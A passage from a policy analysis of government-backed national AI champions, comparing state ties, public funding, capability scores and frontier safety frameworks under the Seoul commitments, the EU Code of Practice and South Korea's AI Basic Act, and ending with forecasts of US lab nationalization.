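In November 2025 Putin asked the government and regional leaders for a national plan to bring generative AI into all key industries by 2030. He saw the plan as the main way to create demand for Russian models, according to NEI Magazine's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions*. Mistral's chief executive asks European governments for much the same thing, but Russian developers have an easier start because the leading American companies have left the Russian market.

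A presidential commission on AI followed in February 2026. Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard* (2026) lists among its members defence minister Andrei Belousov, Sber's Gref and Alexander Bortnikov, who heads the FSB security service. Gref therefore helps to shape policy that will benefit his own bank, while Yandex's only link to the commission is a former executive, Tigran Khudaverdyan. The commission coordinates federal agencies, the central bank and regional governments, and is supposed to identify and "neutralize" threats from AI. In March the government added a subcommittee under Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko, who also co-chairs the commission.

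At a meeting on 10 April, Putin called for foundation models that were globally competitive and as sovereign as possible. TASS's *Putin calls for developing domestic competitive AI models* (2026) explains that he meant Russian companies should carry out the full cycle of development, so that Russian engineers control every parameter. www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026) adds that training should not depend on foreign software libraries. Hardly any developer anywhere could meet that standard, since most use PyTorch, a free library that Meta created. Russian developers also need foreign chips.

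In September, Putin issued more practical orders, telling the government to collect, process and supply data for training "sovereign and national" models (RIA Novosti's *Путин поручил собирать информацию для обучения национальных моделей ИИ* (2026)). The government also has until 1 March 2027 to give scientists a way to use domestic models in their research, and it may set up a trial legal regime for AI at Sirius, a science and education centre on the Black Sea, according to Profile's *Путин поручил обеспечить сбор данных для обучения российских ИИ-моделей* (2026).

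Putin spoke again on 26 November at the AI conference of Sber, a state bank that had released its largest model that morning. He warned that Russia must not let someone "press a button" and stop everything, and said that Russians should set the safety, quality and behaviour requirements for their own models. Neither Yandex nor Sber has signed the Seoul safety commitments. He also proposed updating the national AI strategy to 2036 and ordered nuclear plants to supply power for AI. But Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) also records him saying that the most advanced models were getting more and more expensive, that their commercial success was probably not guaranteed, and that banks lending to such projects were taking a risk.

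### Military use

Putin has said that Russia needs its own language models to guarantee its security and defence, and the defence minister's seat on the commission shows that this aim is serious. But there is little public evidence that the armed forces use GigaChat or Yandex's models in combat. The AI found in Russian weapons is mostly of a different kind. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a Russian strike drone, the V2U, that could find targets by itself using a small computer with an Nvidia module. Such a drone needs image recognition that runs on a cheap chip, and a large chatbot would be of little use to it. Language models could help more with intelligence reports, planning and hacking, but outsiders would rarely see that work.

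### What the models may say

Since March 2022 Russian law has punished people for "discrediting" the armed forces or spreading what the authorities consider false information about them. Russian chatbots often refuse to discuss the war, which is the safest way for a company to keep its model from giving an illegal answer.

In his November speech, Putin argued that a model trained on foreign values passes them on to millions of users without their noticing, and he called for training Russian models on Russian values. Kommersant's *Путин призвал обучать ИИ-модели на отечественных ценностях* (2026) reports that he asked state bodies, scientific institutes and cultural institutions to digitize more material for this purpose, and linked it to the sovereignty of "our thinking". He also said that Russia should avoid excessive bans on AI.

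A speech has no legal force, and developers can interpret "Russian values" in many ways. The September order on training data may have more practical effect, because whoever selects the data can influence a model's answers without instructing Yandex or Sber. This influence is limited when a company publishes its model's weights. Anyone who downloads GigaChat 4 can legally retrain it to answer questions that Sber would prefer it to avoid.

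## Safety commitments and what became of them

In May 2024 G42, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), Mistral and Naver joined twelve other companies in promising to publish rules for handling dangerous models. G42 and Naver did so, but Mistral and TII had not by December 2025. The EU and South Korea have since brought in safety laws, but the strictest duties apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and most of the champions' models fall below that threshold.

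### What the companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul. DSIT listed the 16 signatories. The commitments cover severe risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. Each company agreed to assess its models for such risks at every stage, to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, and to explain how it would stay below them. It also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported. The companies had until the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, to publish safety frameworks covering these points.

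The commitments are voluntary, so nobody can penalize a company for breaking them, and companies may leave sensitive commercial information out of what they publish. They also cover only "frontier AI", meaning models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company with weaker models can argue that it has nothing to report yet. Companies are also supposed to take advice on their thresholds from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate. For G42, the home government is not really an outsider, because the company's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser.

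HUMAIN and Noetra did not exist in May 2024, when companies signed the main safety commitments at the Seoul summit. Aleph Alpha, Yandex and Sber did not sign, and neither did LG AI Research, SK Telecom or Upstage, the three teams still in South Korea's contest. LG and SK Telecom did join a looser "Seoul business pledge" the next day. According to Asia Business Daily's *Commitment to Responsible AI Development*, it covered cooperation with safety institutes and measures such as watermarks to identify AI-generated content. South Korea, which co-hosted the summit, is now funding the three remaining teams. Naver signed the main commitments but lost its place in the contest in January 2026.

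### Which frameworks exist

METR, an American non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, keeps an index of the frameworks called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. As of December 2025, it listed Mistral and TII among six signatories that had published none. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checked the twelve published frameworks for nine elements, including capability thresholds, protection of model weights and conditions for halting work. The table shows how many of the nine each champion's framework contained. It includes Cohere, which plans to absorb Aleph Alpha.

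| Developer | Framework | Dangers covered | Elements present, of nine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G42 | February 2025 | Biological weapons, cyberattacks | 9 |
| Naver | June 2024, new version July 2026 | Loss of control, misuse (2024 version) | 5 (2024 version) |
| Cohere | Published by December 2025 | Malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination, insecure code | 4 |
| Mistral | None by December 2025 | | |
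| TII | None by December 2025 | | |

G42 received full marks, as did Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The marks are weak evidence of the quality of G42's framework, because METR recorded only whether each element was present and had also helped G42 write it.

The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, graded all 16 original signatories when the deadline passed. None got better than a B-, and the group named Mistral, Meta and xAI among the majority that had not kept every part of the promise. The grades are one campaigning group's opinion, but whether Mistral had published a framework is a factual question, and the group's finding on it matches METR's index.

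### G42's thresholds

G42 released its AI safety framework a few days before the deadline (The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern*, 2025). Under the framework, a model crosses the biological threshold if it could enable "an individual with only introductory biology experience" to develop a biological weapon, or if it makes it easier to design new weapons that could do substantially more damage than existing ones.

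This is fairly specific about whom the model would be helping, but less specific about how much help is too much. G42 could apply it with a "human uplift" study like those of Britain's AI Security Institute, but would still have to decide how much improvement to allow.

G42's *Frontier AI Safety Framework* requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous models and sets them out on two four-level scales, one for misuse by customers and one for theft of the model's weights. The first scale starts with basic safeguards, adds real-time monitoring and filtering of prompts at level 2, and requires adversarial testing and a phased release at level 3. G42 would consider publishing weights only at the lowest security level, for a model with no significant security risks. The framework mentions autonomous operation and advanced manipulation as dangers that G42 might add later.

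A governance board oversees the framework. The four members G42 named at the launch all work for the company: its chief responsible AI officer, its head of responsible AI, its head of technology risk and its general counsel, Martin Edelman. G42 also promised annual external reviews and a public transparency report. These matter more than the board because only they could show outsiders whether G42 follows its own rules. METR's index recorded no revision of the framework by December 2025.

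The framework also applies to a small part of G42's business. The strongest models running on its computers will mostly belong to American companies such as OpenAI, which have their own frameworks.

### Naver's change of direction

Naver published its *AI Safety Framework* on 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after the summit and well ahead of most signatories. The framework covered misuse, such as making biochemical weapons, and loss of control, which Naver defined, more starkly than most companies had, as AI "causing severe disempowerment of the human species".

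Naver planned to assess its most advanced systems for loss-of-control risk every three months, or sooner if performance had risen sixfold. METR does not count this as a capability threshold, which seems right, since it determines when Naver runs a test but does not define what result would be too dangerous. The sixfold trigger is also hard to apply, because a model that already scores 20 per cent on a test cannot raise its score sixfold. Naver suggested using training computation as a stand-in for performance, but models can improve considerably without a sixfold increase in computation, as Mistral's Large 4 did in its last three weeks of training.

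To address misuse, Naver classified systems by whether they had a general or special purpose and by how much they needed safety guardrails. It would deploy a general-purpose system that needed guardrails only after adding them, and would not deploy a special-purpose system that needed guardrails.

On 7 July 2026 Naver published a new version, Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), and began calling the old one a beta.

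| | June 2024 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What Naver assesses | AI systems, with language models as the main concern | Services, such as a shopping agent |
| Loss of control | One of two risk categories | No category |
| Timing | Every three months, or at a sixfold gain | Before or after launch, depending on the service |
| Strictest outcome | "Do not deploy" | Impact assessment before launch, further evaluation afterwards |
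| Final decision | The board or its risk committee | The board or its risk committee |

The new categories combine three groups to protect (users, the public and the "AI service ecosystem") with three values: life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination. Naver explains that its services now mix several models, some from outside the company, so testing one model at a time no longer shows whether a service is safe. That is a good reason to add service reviews but not to drop loss of control as a risk category, since Naver still trains models and is introducing agents that act on users' behalf.

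Naver set up an AI Safety Center in March 2026 and promises to consult independent experts. It still checks whether services meet its safety standards and could hold one back. But its new framework no longer describes any case in which it must do so, and describing such cases was the core of the Seoul promise.

### Mistral without a framework

In the three weeks between the preview of Large 4 and the release of its weights, Mistral had cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and "state authorities" try to make the model misbehave, using a version with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities. By Mistral's own measure, the released model refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious cyber requests (Mistral AI), the highest rate among the open models the company compared.

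Mistral promised in Seoul to decide in advance what result would stop a release. Without a published threshold, nobody outside the company can tell how low a refusal rate, or what other test finding, would have led it to withhold the weights. Mistral also discloses little about how it builds its models. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, part of an index of AI developers, gives it zero for disclosing how it acquires training data.

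### The EU's Code of Practice

European law now requires much of what the Seoul signatories promised. The AI Act's transparency and copyright duties begin when training a model takes 10²³ operations, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The duty to make a model safe and secure begins at 10²⁵ operations.

The Act is vague about how to do this, so a July 2025 Code of Practice fills in the details. Developers can comply with the Act in other ways, but most large ones signed the code. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki lists Mistral, Aleph Alpha, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

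The safety chapter applies only to models above the higher threshold and others that the Commission considers equally risky. It requires a written safety framework and a report on each model, which the company gives to the Commission's AI Office by the time of release. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, lists four dangers that every such company has to address:

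- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation

G42's framework would cover only part of this list. The company must define measurable levels of risk for each danger, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. It therefore has to describe a more dangerous model before building one, which many voluntary frameworks do not require.

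The Code also requires companies to decide who is responsible for each risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) separates four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who manage it, and providing assurance that the system works. Companies must give the people in these jobs enough staff, money, information and computing power.

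Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules by demanding documents, running its own evaluations and requesting corrections. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains these powers but argues that they still leave too much to the companies, which decide what counts as "safe", which test is conclusive and when to stop testing. It calls for a public list of these choices so that outsiders can compare them. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the labs.

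The safety chapter almost certainly doesn't apply to Aleph Alpha's Kolibri. The model has 3.46 billion active parameters, so its training would have passed the threshold of 10²⁵ operations only if the company had used about 480 trillion tokens, more than 25 times what Yandex used for its latest base model. Mistral's Large 4 is much closer to the threshold and may well have passed it. If so, Mistral must give the AI Office the kind of framework it failed to publish after Seoul, and could face a fine, which would be capped at about €30 million if the company meets its 2026 revenue target. The public might still not see the framework, because under the Code companies publish only a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

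### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of the largest systems have to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a process for handling safety incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The accompanying decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. The Act sets separate duties for "high-impact" uses in sensitive areas, a category Naver borrowed for its new framework.

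No team in the Korean contest could have reached 10²⁶ operations on state chips, because a thousand B200 processors would need about three and a half years. The 10,000 Vera Rubin chips in the planned frontier project could do it in a little over four months, even if they were no faster than B200s. The state-owned part of Korean AI may therefore be the first to come under the country's strictest safety duty.

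The penalties are mild. The largest fine is 30 million won, or about $22,000, and the government has said it will hold off on fines for at least the first year. The ministry that receives the safety reports also runs the contest and is planning the frontier project, so it would be checking a company that it had chosen and funded.

### Whether state backing makes developers safer

None of the governments in the nine cases is known to make money or computing power conditional on a published safety framework. South Korea comes closest. Its ministry praised the reliability and risk management of LG's model in August, according to Lee, and LG kept its chips. But it is unclear how much these qualities contributed to LG's score, and "reliability" may mean mostly that the model gives correct answers. The US government's conditions on G42's chips cover who may use them but barely cover what a model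 trained on them might do.

This is a missed opportunity, since a government that hands out scarce processors can influence a developer's safety practices more than any voluntary pledge can. South Korea could have required each team to publish a safety framework before it received its chips, which would have been a small burden on the teams. The ministry has not yet chosen a recipient for the frontier project, so it could still set that condition there.

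A company's foreign partners may influence it more than its owner does. Abu Dhabi's two developers, G42 and TII, signed the same promise, and overlapping groups of officials oversee them, but only G42 published a framework. In February 2025 G42 wanted American chips and had recently taken money from Microsoft, so it had good reason to look responsible to Americans. TII releases small models that anyone can download, and no foreign supplier was asking it for reassurance. This is a guess based on only two developers, but it explains the difference between them better than any account based on state ownership.

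Close ties can also help with testing. French officials are well placed to get early access to Mistral's models, and the "state authorities" who tested Large 4 could presumably have warned the company about a serious problem. But they were also potential customers for its cyber capabilities, which is a different role from safety inspector.

### Are the models too weak to need rules?

The best excuse for not having a safety framework, and a persuasive one for many champions, is that the developer's models are not dangerous enough to need one. TII's 7-billion-parameter model for Emirati dialect is not going to give anyone help with making a biological weapon that better models could not give. A small laboratory that spent months on a framework for it would be wasting its researchers' time.

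The excuse that a model is too weak to need a threshold is much less convincing for Mistral, at least in cybersecurity, because the company sells Large 4 as a leader in that field. When it launched the preview, Mistral advertised the model as one of the five best in the world on Artificial Analysis' cyber index and reported that it had solved 93 per cent of Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from security competitions. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) judges that outside tests confirmed the claims about cybersecurity but exposed gaps in programming. These tests are mainly about finding and repairing flaws, but an attacker also has to find a flaw and show that it works.

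Mistral could reply that Chinese developers had already released open models with higher scores on the same index, so Large 4 gave attackers little that they could not download elsewhere. That is probably true of this model. But the same reasoning would let every developer except the leader skip safety work, and Mistral's next release may not trail other open models.

Once Mistral makes a model's weights public, nobody can cut off access to them. This is a selling point (Goodtech's *Mistral Large 4*), but it also means that the company can't recall a version that turns out to be dangerous. A refusal rate of 96.6 per cent means that about one malicious request in 30 gets through, and anyone with the weights and some skill can train the model to stop refusing.

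Developers can also catch up quickly. Motif produced a model that ranked tenth in the world after six months in the Korean contest, while G42 gave itself more than a year to fully implement its framework. A developer that waits until its models are clearly dangerous to start writing rules could easily release two or three more before the rules take effect.

A developer behind the frontier doesn't need a safety framework as long as Anthropic's. METR has written a sample for such companies, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*. A few pages would be enough for TII to state which tests it runs on each new Falcon model and which result would make it keep the weights private until it had stronger safeguards.

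## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the nine cases by the six ties between a state and a lab, and the last column gives the developer's current aim. A dash means no significant use of the tie is known.

| Case | Ownership | Leadership | Money and compute | Purchasing | Law | Foreign dealings | Present aim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abu Dhabi: G42 and MGX | State fund among the owners | President's brother chairs both | State capital | Government cloud on G42's infrastructure | – | Government negotiates chip terms with Washington | Infrastructure and shares in foreign labs |
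| Abu Dhabi: TII | Part of the government | Cabinet chairman appoints parent body's board | Yearly appropriation | – | Parent body created by law | – | Small and Arabic models |
| Saudi Arabia: HUMAIN | State fund 51%, Aramco 49% | Crown prince chairs | Equity, loans, land, power | Ministries and Aramco | – | Chip agreement with Washington | Infrastructure |
| France: Mistral | Small stake | – | Part of a bank loan | Army and civil service | Argued for lighter AI Act | Can block a foreign takeover | Leading general models |
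| Germany: Aleph Alpha | One-euro stake in Cohere planned | Special rights, unpublished | Little | Little | Argued for lighter AI Act | Declaration with Canada before the merger | Specialised models and software |
| United Kingdom | Small stakes in start-ups | – | State supercomputers | Pilot projects | – | Can block takeovers of British AI companies | Access to foreign leading models |
| South Korea | None yet, shares planned for 2027 | – | Chips and data | Free public chatbots | Contest rules on foreign weights | – | Leading and industrial models |
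| Japan: Noetra | Patents and equipment, no shares | – | Up to 1 trillion yen | No known orders | – | Plan to publish weights only within Japan | Models for robots and factories |
| Russia: Yandex and Sber | Majority of Sber, none of Yandex | Former minister runs Sber | Sber's own profits | Plan to create demand | Rules that forced Yandex's sale | Officials approved Yandex's buyers | General models |

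South Korea has the strictest purchasing rule. The consortia building its public chatbots must run at least half of the service on Korean models that meet the contest's standards, according to *AI지원 韓中日 다른 접근..."더 줄까"에서 벗어나야* (안, 2026). 안, an adjunct professor at Sejong University, objects that guaranteed demand removes the pressure to compete. Upstage had been selling its newest model at a 90 per cent discount to win users, and a quota would give it less reason to do so. Japan's Digital Agency instead chose seven suppliers for a platform that about 180,000 officials can use.

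### Public money on one scale

South Korea, Japan, France and Saudi Arabia together put roughly $9 billion a year of public money into their champions and related programmes, converted at 1,340 won, 161 yen and €0.87 to the dollar. The figures for South Korea's existing contest and for GENIAC come from 안.

| Programme | Public money | Calculation | Dollars per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea, frontier project | 4.7 trillion won in 2027 | 4.7 trillion ÷ 1,340 | $3.5 billion |
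| South Korea, existing contest | 530 billion won, mid-2025 to end of 2027 | 530 billion ÷ 1,340 ÷ 2.5 | $0.16 billion |
| Japan, Noetra | Up to 1 trillion yen over five years | 1 trillion ÷ 161 ÷ 5 | $1.2 billion |
| Japan, GENIAC | 33.9 billion yen over about two years | 33.9 billion ÷ 161 ÷ 2 | $0.1 billion |
| France, June 2026 package | €655 million | 655 million ÷ 0.87, if spent in one year | $0.75 billion at most |
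| Saudi Arabia, HUMAIN | $2.6 billion from Aramco and $0.67 billion in state financing | 2.6 + 0.67 | $3.3 billion |

In February 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors to expect capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion that year, mostly on data centres and the machines in them. At the midpoint of that range, Alphabet would spend $9 billion, the four governments' total for a year, in about 18 days.

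Some of the $9 billion pays for things other than models or chips. HUMAIN's $3 billion investment in xAI was larger than Aramco's whole cash contribution. The French package also covers research and help for businesses. South Korea's figure is high because the country is buying several years' worth of chips at once.

Private plans are far larger. In *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, Kan, Wang and Patel (2026) describe a $919 billion plan by Korean companies for 18.4 gigawatts of data centres by 2035. The plan works out to nearly $100 billion a year and almost exactly $50 billion per gigawatt, which is Mensch's rule of thumb. But they expect much of this capacity to go to Anthropic or OpenAI. In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write that the UAE has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024, or around $60 billion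 a year, although some of that money bought shares in foreign companies.

### The capability gap in October 2026

The best-scoring champion is a long way behind the leading American and Chinese models. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Its version 5, published on 27 October, gave these scores, along with Mistral's from the company's Artificial Analysis page:

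| Model | Country | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | United States | 58 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | United States | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 | China | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 26 |

Large 4 was therefore 32 points behind the best American model and 20 behind the best Chinese one, Kimi, whose weights Moonshot had not yet released. It was only 6 points behind the best Chinese models that anyone could download at the time. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place the next day, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so the American lead has probably grown.

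Mistral is also at a disadvantage on price. At its lowest effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at $0.98 per task, while Large 4 scored 26 at $2.06. Large 4 does, however, give customers control over the weights.

The Korean contestants' scores come from older and easier versions of the index. The preview of Mistral's Large 4 scored 38 in early October, according to Downing, and 25 on version 5. Edaily reports that Motif 3 scored 47 in August on version 4.1.1, while Opper's *Motif 3* lists it at 33.6 on a later version. If Large 4's 38 came from that later version, Mistral led Motif by about four points. Upstage improved quickly, and its newer model scored 42 in August, according to Money Today (2026). Russia's GigaChat 4 came out a month after the October comparison.

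The gap may matter most in cyber defence. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American evaluation of the Chinese open model Kimi K3 in July 2026. Kimi K3 was tested on 41 recent flaws in a browser component and never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious outcome. The best closed models, with their safeguards switched off, did so on 20. A government that relies on open-weight models is therefore weakest in one of the areas where it most wants insurance.

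Matching an old model is much easier than catching up with the leaders. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of performance every eight months, while the cost of training frontier models has more than tripled each year since 2020. They conclude that a determined state can always build last year's model. Motif's results support this, since Kan and colleagues estimate that Motif's computing, including experiments, cost only about $15 million.

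### American chips and foreign weights

All nine cases depend on chips designed in the United States. HUMAIN's suppliers other than Nvidia are also American, and Russia gets some American chips despite sanctions. South Korea comes closest to having an alternative, but its companies still plan to buy Nvidia chips. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the planned purchases at more than 260,000 chips.

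South Korea also tried to reserve part of a national computing centre for domestic chips. Two tenders in 2025 attracted no bidders, according to 안. The government had wanted a 51 per cent public stake, the right to make private partners buy that stake back, and Korean processors to make up as much as half of the centre's chips by 2030. It then cut the stake to below 30 per cent and dropped the other two conditions, and a consortium led by Samsung SDS bid. 안 blames the chip requirement for the delay and calls this an unusually clean policy experiment. But the government changed all three conditions at once, so investors may have objected mainly to state control or the buy-back clause.

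Korean processors are finding customers abroad. FuriosaAI plans to supply more than 8,800 processors to a data centre in Stockholm. However, these are for running models, and the teams in the contest still train their models on Nvidia processors.

Dependence on foreign model weights is easier to escape. HUMAIN's ALLaM was built on Meta's Llama, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, and Abu Dhabi's university started K2 Think from Alibaba's Qwen. But Mistral, the remaining Korean teams and, by its own account, Yandex now train leading products from scratch. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, finds that about 40 per cent of government-backed model projects train from scratch, the highest share yet. Nearly all of these models are small or well behind the frontier. They may become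 more useful if Meta and Alibaba publish fewer of their best models, as Consensus Drift expects.

### The retreat from leading general models

Several champions have given up competing with the best general models. TII moved to small and Arabic models, Aleph Alpha to software and German-language models, and Japan to AI for robots and factories. HUMAIN still wants a leading model but makes its money from computing power. CNAS found that infrastructure made up 80 per cent of new sovereign AI projects in the first half of 2026, up from 62 per cent in the previous six months. Models for single industries, such as one for Korean shipbuilding, are also becoming more common.

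The exceptions are too important to call this a general retreat. Mistral, Sber and Abu Dhabi's university have all released large general models since September, and South Korea plans to spend far more on them than before. G42 and the British government were never competing to build such models.

Champions usually stop competing on general models, as Aleph Alpha did, when customers can download a better one for free. But a specialised model can also lose its advantage if the next general model handles Emirati Arabic or factory robots well enough.

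### Public capital in one place

Japan and South Korea have each moved from supporting many developers towards putting large sums into one project, though neither has abandoned its earlier programme. Japan does not own shares in Noetra, and South Korea has not yet chosen who will receive its money, so "concentrated public capital" describes what the two governments plan better than what they have done.

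The other cases don't follow this path. Saudi Arabia began with one company, HUMAIN, which is now trying to bring in outside capital. Abu Dhabi added a second public model developer, and Britain still spreads small sums among start-ups. Germany gave Aleph Alpha very little money and then took a one-euro stake in its foreign buyer, while Canada makes the large investment. Even South Korea had to reduce the state's planned share of the computing centre before anyone would bid. Only two neighbouring countries follow the path, and both want more chips than their earlier grants could buy, so they are weak evidence of a worldwide trend.

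### Ownership and success

The size of the state's stake is a poor guide to how well a champion does. Mistral, which has a small public shareholding, has the best independently tested model, but Aleph Alpha, which had no federal shareholder, dropped out. Majority state-owned Sber may have a model close to Mistral's, but the fully state-owned HUMAIN and the government laboratory TII do not have one.

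Motif had fewer than 30 staff, had raised $17 million and had no state shareholder when it produced the contest's highest-scoring model. According to Kan and colleagues, the expert judges worried that foreign investors could take Motif's technology abroad, though the contest already required teams to publish their work. Kan and colleagues think Motif may now have to leave South Korea to find money and chips, even though the programme was meant to keep AI in the country.

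These cases do not show that state ownership makes models worse. Mistral could stay mostly private because its early models attracted investors, whereas Saudi Arabia had no comparable start-up that it could have left in private hands. How the companies rank also depends on the measure of success. HUMAIN's owners have obtained land and electricity on a scale that Mistral could not, though few of HUMAIN's data centres are open.

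### Comparisons across more countries

These nine cases are unusual. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* tracks 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries outside the United States and China. Forty per cent of those countries have only one project. Most governments are buying some computing power or adapting a foreign model and have nothing like HUMAIN or Noetra.

CNAS finds that the UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed investment. Its totals mix announcements, signed contracts and money already spent, so they are better evidence of what is planned than of what has been done. Nvidia supplies 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects, and at least three-fifths of all projects have a foreign partner, usually American. But the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent between April and August 2026.

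Other studies reach similar conclusions about independence. *Sovereign AI* (2025) treats it as a matter of degree, CSET uses the term "partial sovereignty", and Brookings (2026) argues that countries must manage their dependence because they cannot end it. This is correct but does little to tell countries apart, since even the United States relies on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines. The agreement also partly reflects shared evidence, as Woodward and Rogoyski use CNAS's data for their comparison. They class Japan's policy as "selective fallback", which fits its earlier subsidies better than a plan for 27,500 of Nvidia's newest chips.

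The nine cases were chosen because they have prominent champions, or a notable substitute for one, so they cannot show whether having a champion is better than not having one. That would require a comparison with similar countries that spent the money on training staff or renting models. The cases are also not independent. Samsung led Mistral's latest funding round, MGX is a partner in its French campus, and HUMAIN works with both Mistral and Cohere. If Mistral succeeds, it will be hard to say how much French policy contributed.

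### Why the countries chose differently

South Korea and Japan are both rich democracies and American allies with large industrial companies, so neither their political systems nor their alliances can explain why South Korea wants a frontier model and Japan wants robots. Existing industry explains part of the difference, because Japan's robot makers have data that foreign labs lack. But South Korea also has car factories and shipyards, and could have made the same choice. Its ministers seem to have reacted more strongly than Japan's to the arrival of Claude Mythos.

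France and Germany had similar access to European capital, and the quality of Mistral's early models probably explains more of the difference between them than anything their governments did.

The Gulf states build on such a scale because they have oil money, and royals chair the companies because of the states' political systems. Political systems are less useful for explaining what the companies do. None of the governments in Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Moscow faces serious parliamentary opposition, yet Abu Dhabi buys shares in American labs, Riyadh mostly builds data centres, and the Kremlin wants domestic models.

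Relations with Washington explain much of that last difference. Russia can't buy what Abu Dhabi buys, whereas Britain has had good enough access to American models to manage without its own. CNAS (2026) argued in February that many allies were hedging against a change in American rules. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, after the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June, other countries worried more about American control than about the dangerous capabilities that had prompted the withdrawal. An alliance therefore reduces the need for a champion only as long as the ally expects its access to last.

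## Do these cases predict the course of the United States and China?

The nine cases are a fairly good guide to the methods that the American and Chinese governments may use on their leading labs, but a poor guide to how far either government will go, or when. Forecasters disagree mostly about how far the governments will go.

### Forecasts for the American labs

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known forecast in 2024. In "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He expects the leading labs to merge, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

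His main reason is that he thinks no private company can protect its models from Chinese spies without help from American intelligence agencies, who would strictly vet and constantly monitor staff. He also doubts that officials will let a chief executive command what he expects to be the most powerful weapon in existence. On safety, he expects a frantic year in which someone must decide, on ambiguous data, whether to delay a training run by three months. He thinks regulators would be too slow to do this, and competing labs might refuse to wait. He expects politicians to act late and then all at once, as they did over covid in March 2020.

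Aschenbrenner allows that a government project need not literally nationalize the labs. He would still count an arrangement in which they worked for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, which makes his prediction hard to refute. It differs from milder forecasts in predicting a merger of the labs and a single chain of command.

The main rival forecast, also from 2024 and called "soft nationalization", predicts that the US government will gain control through many partial measures, such as liaison officers inside the labs, checks on customers, approval of large training runs, and perhaps seats on boards. Ownership would be a last resort because the labs are extremely expensive, some are deeply integrated into companies such as Google, and American politicians tend to credit competition for the country's lead. If a few of these measures give officials the security they want, they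 have little reason to buy the labs.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, from June 2026, updates this forecast and lists the government's levers in the order it would use them. The government would first demand information, such as test results and incident reports. It would then gain a say in who may use a model. Next, it would bring labs into classified work, with secure sites and priority access to chips and power. A formal takeover would become a serious option only if these steps failed or a crisis occurred. The most likely result is private companies that operate like the defence industry.

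Others expect the labs to stay more fully private. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* points out that armies depend on electricity, steel, explosives and computing, yet the American government is only a customer for them, and often not the largest. Nationalizing such industries would be costly, and governments have kept their secrets and their technological lead without it. This weakens the comparison with the atomic bomb. But far fewer companies can train a frontier model than can generate electricity, which gives the government more reason to worry about each lab and leaves it fewer to control. The government also took over the country's private railways in 1917, during the First World War, and returned them to their owners in 1920.

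By 2025, some writers on government projects had become more interested in practical obstacles and legal methods. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) repeats Aschenbrenner's warning about Chinese espionage but adds that such a project would be hard to set up and secure. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how the government might get one without buying anything. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and make companies accept defence contracts. If the government used it to reserve most of the chips, nobody else could train a frontier model.

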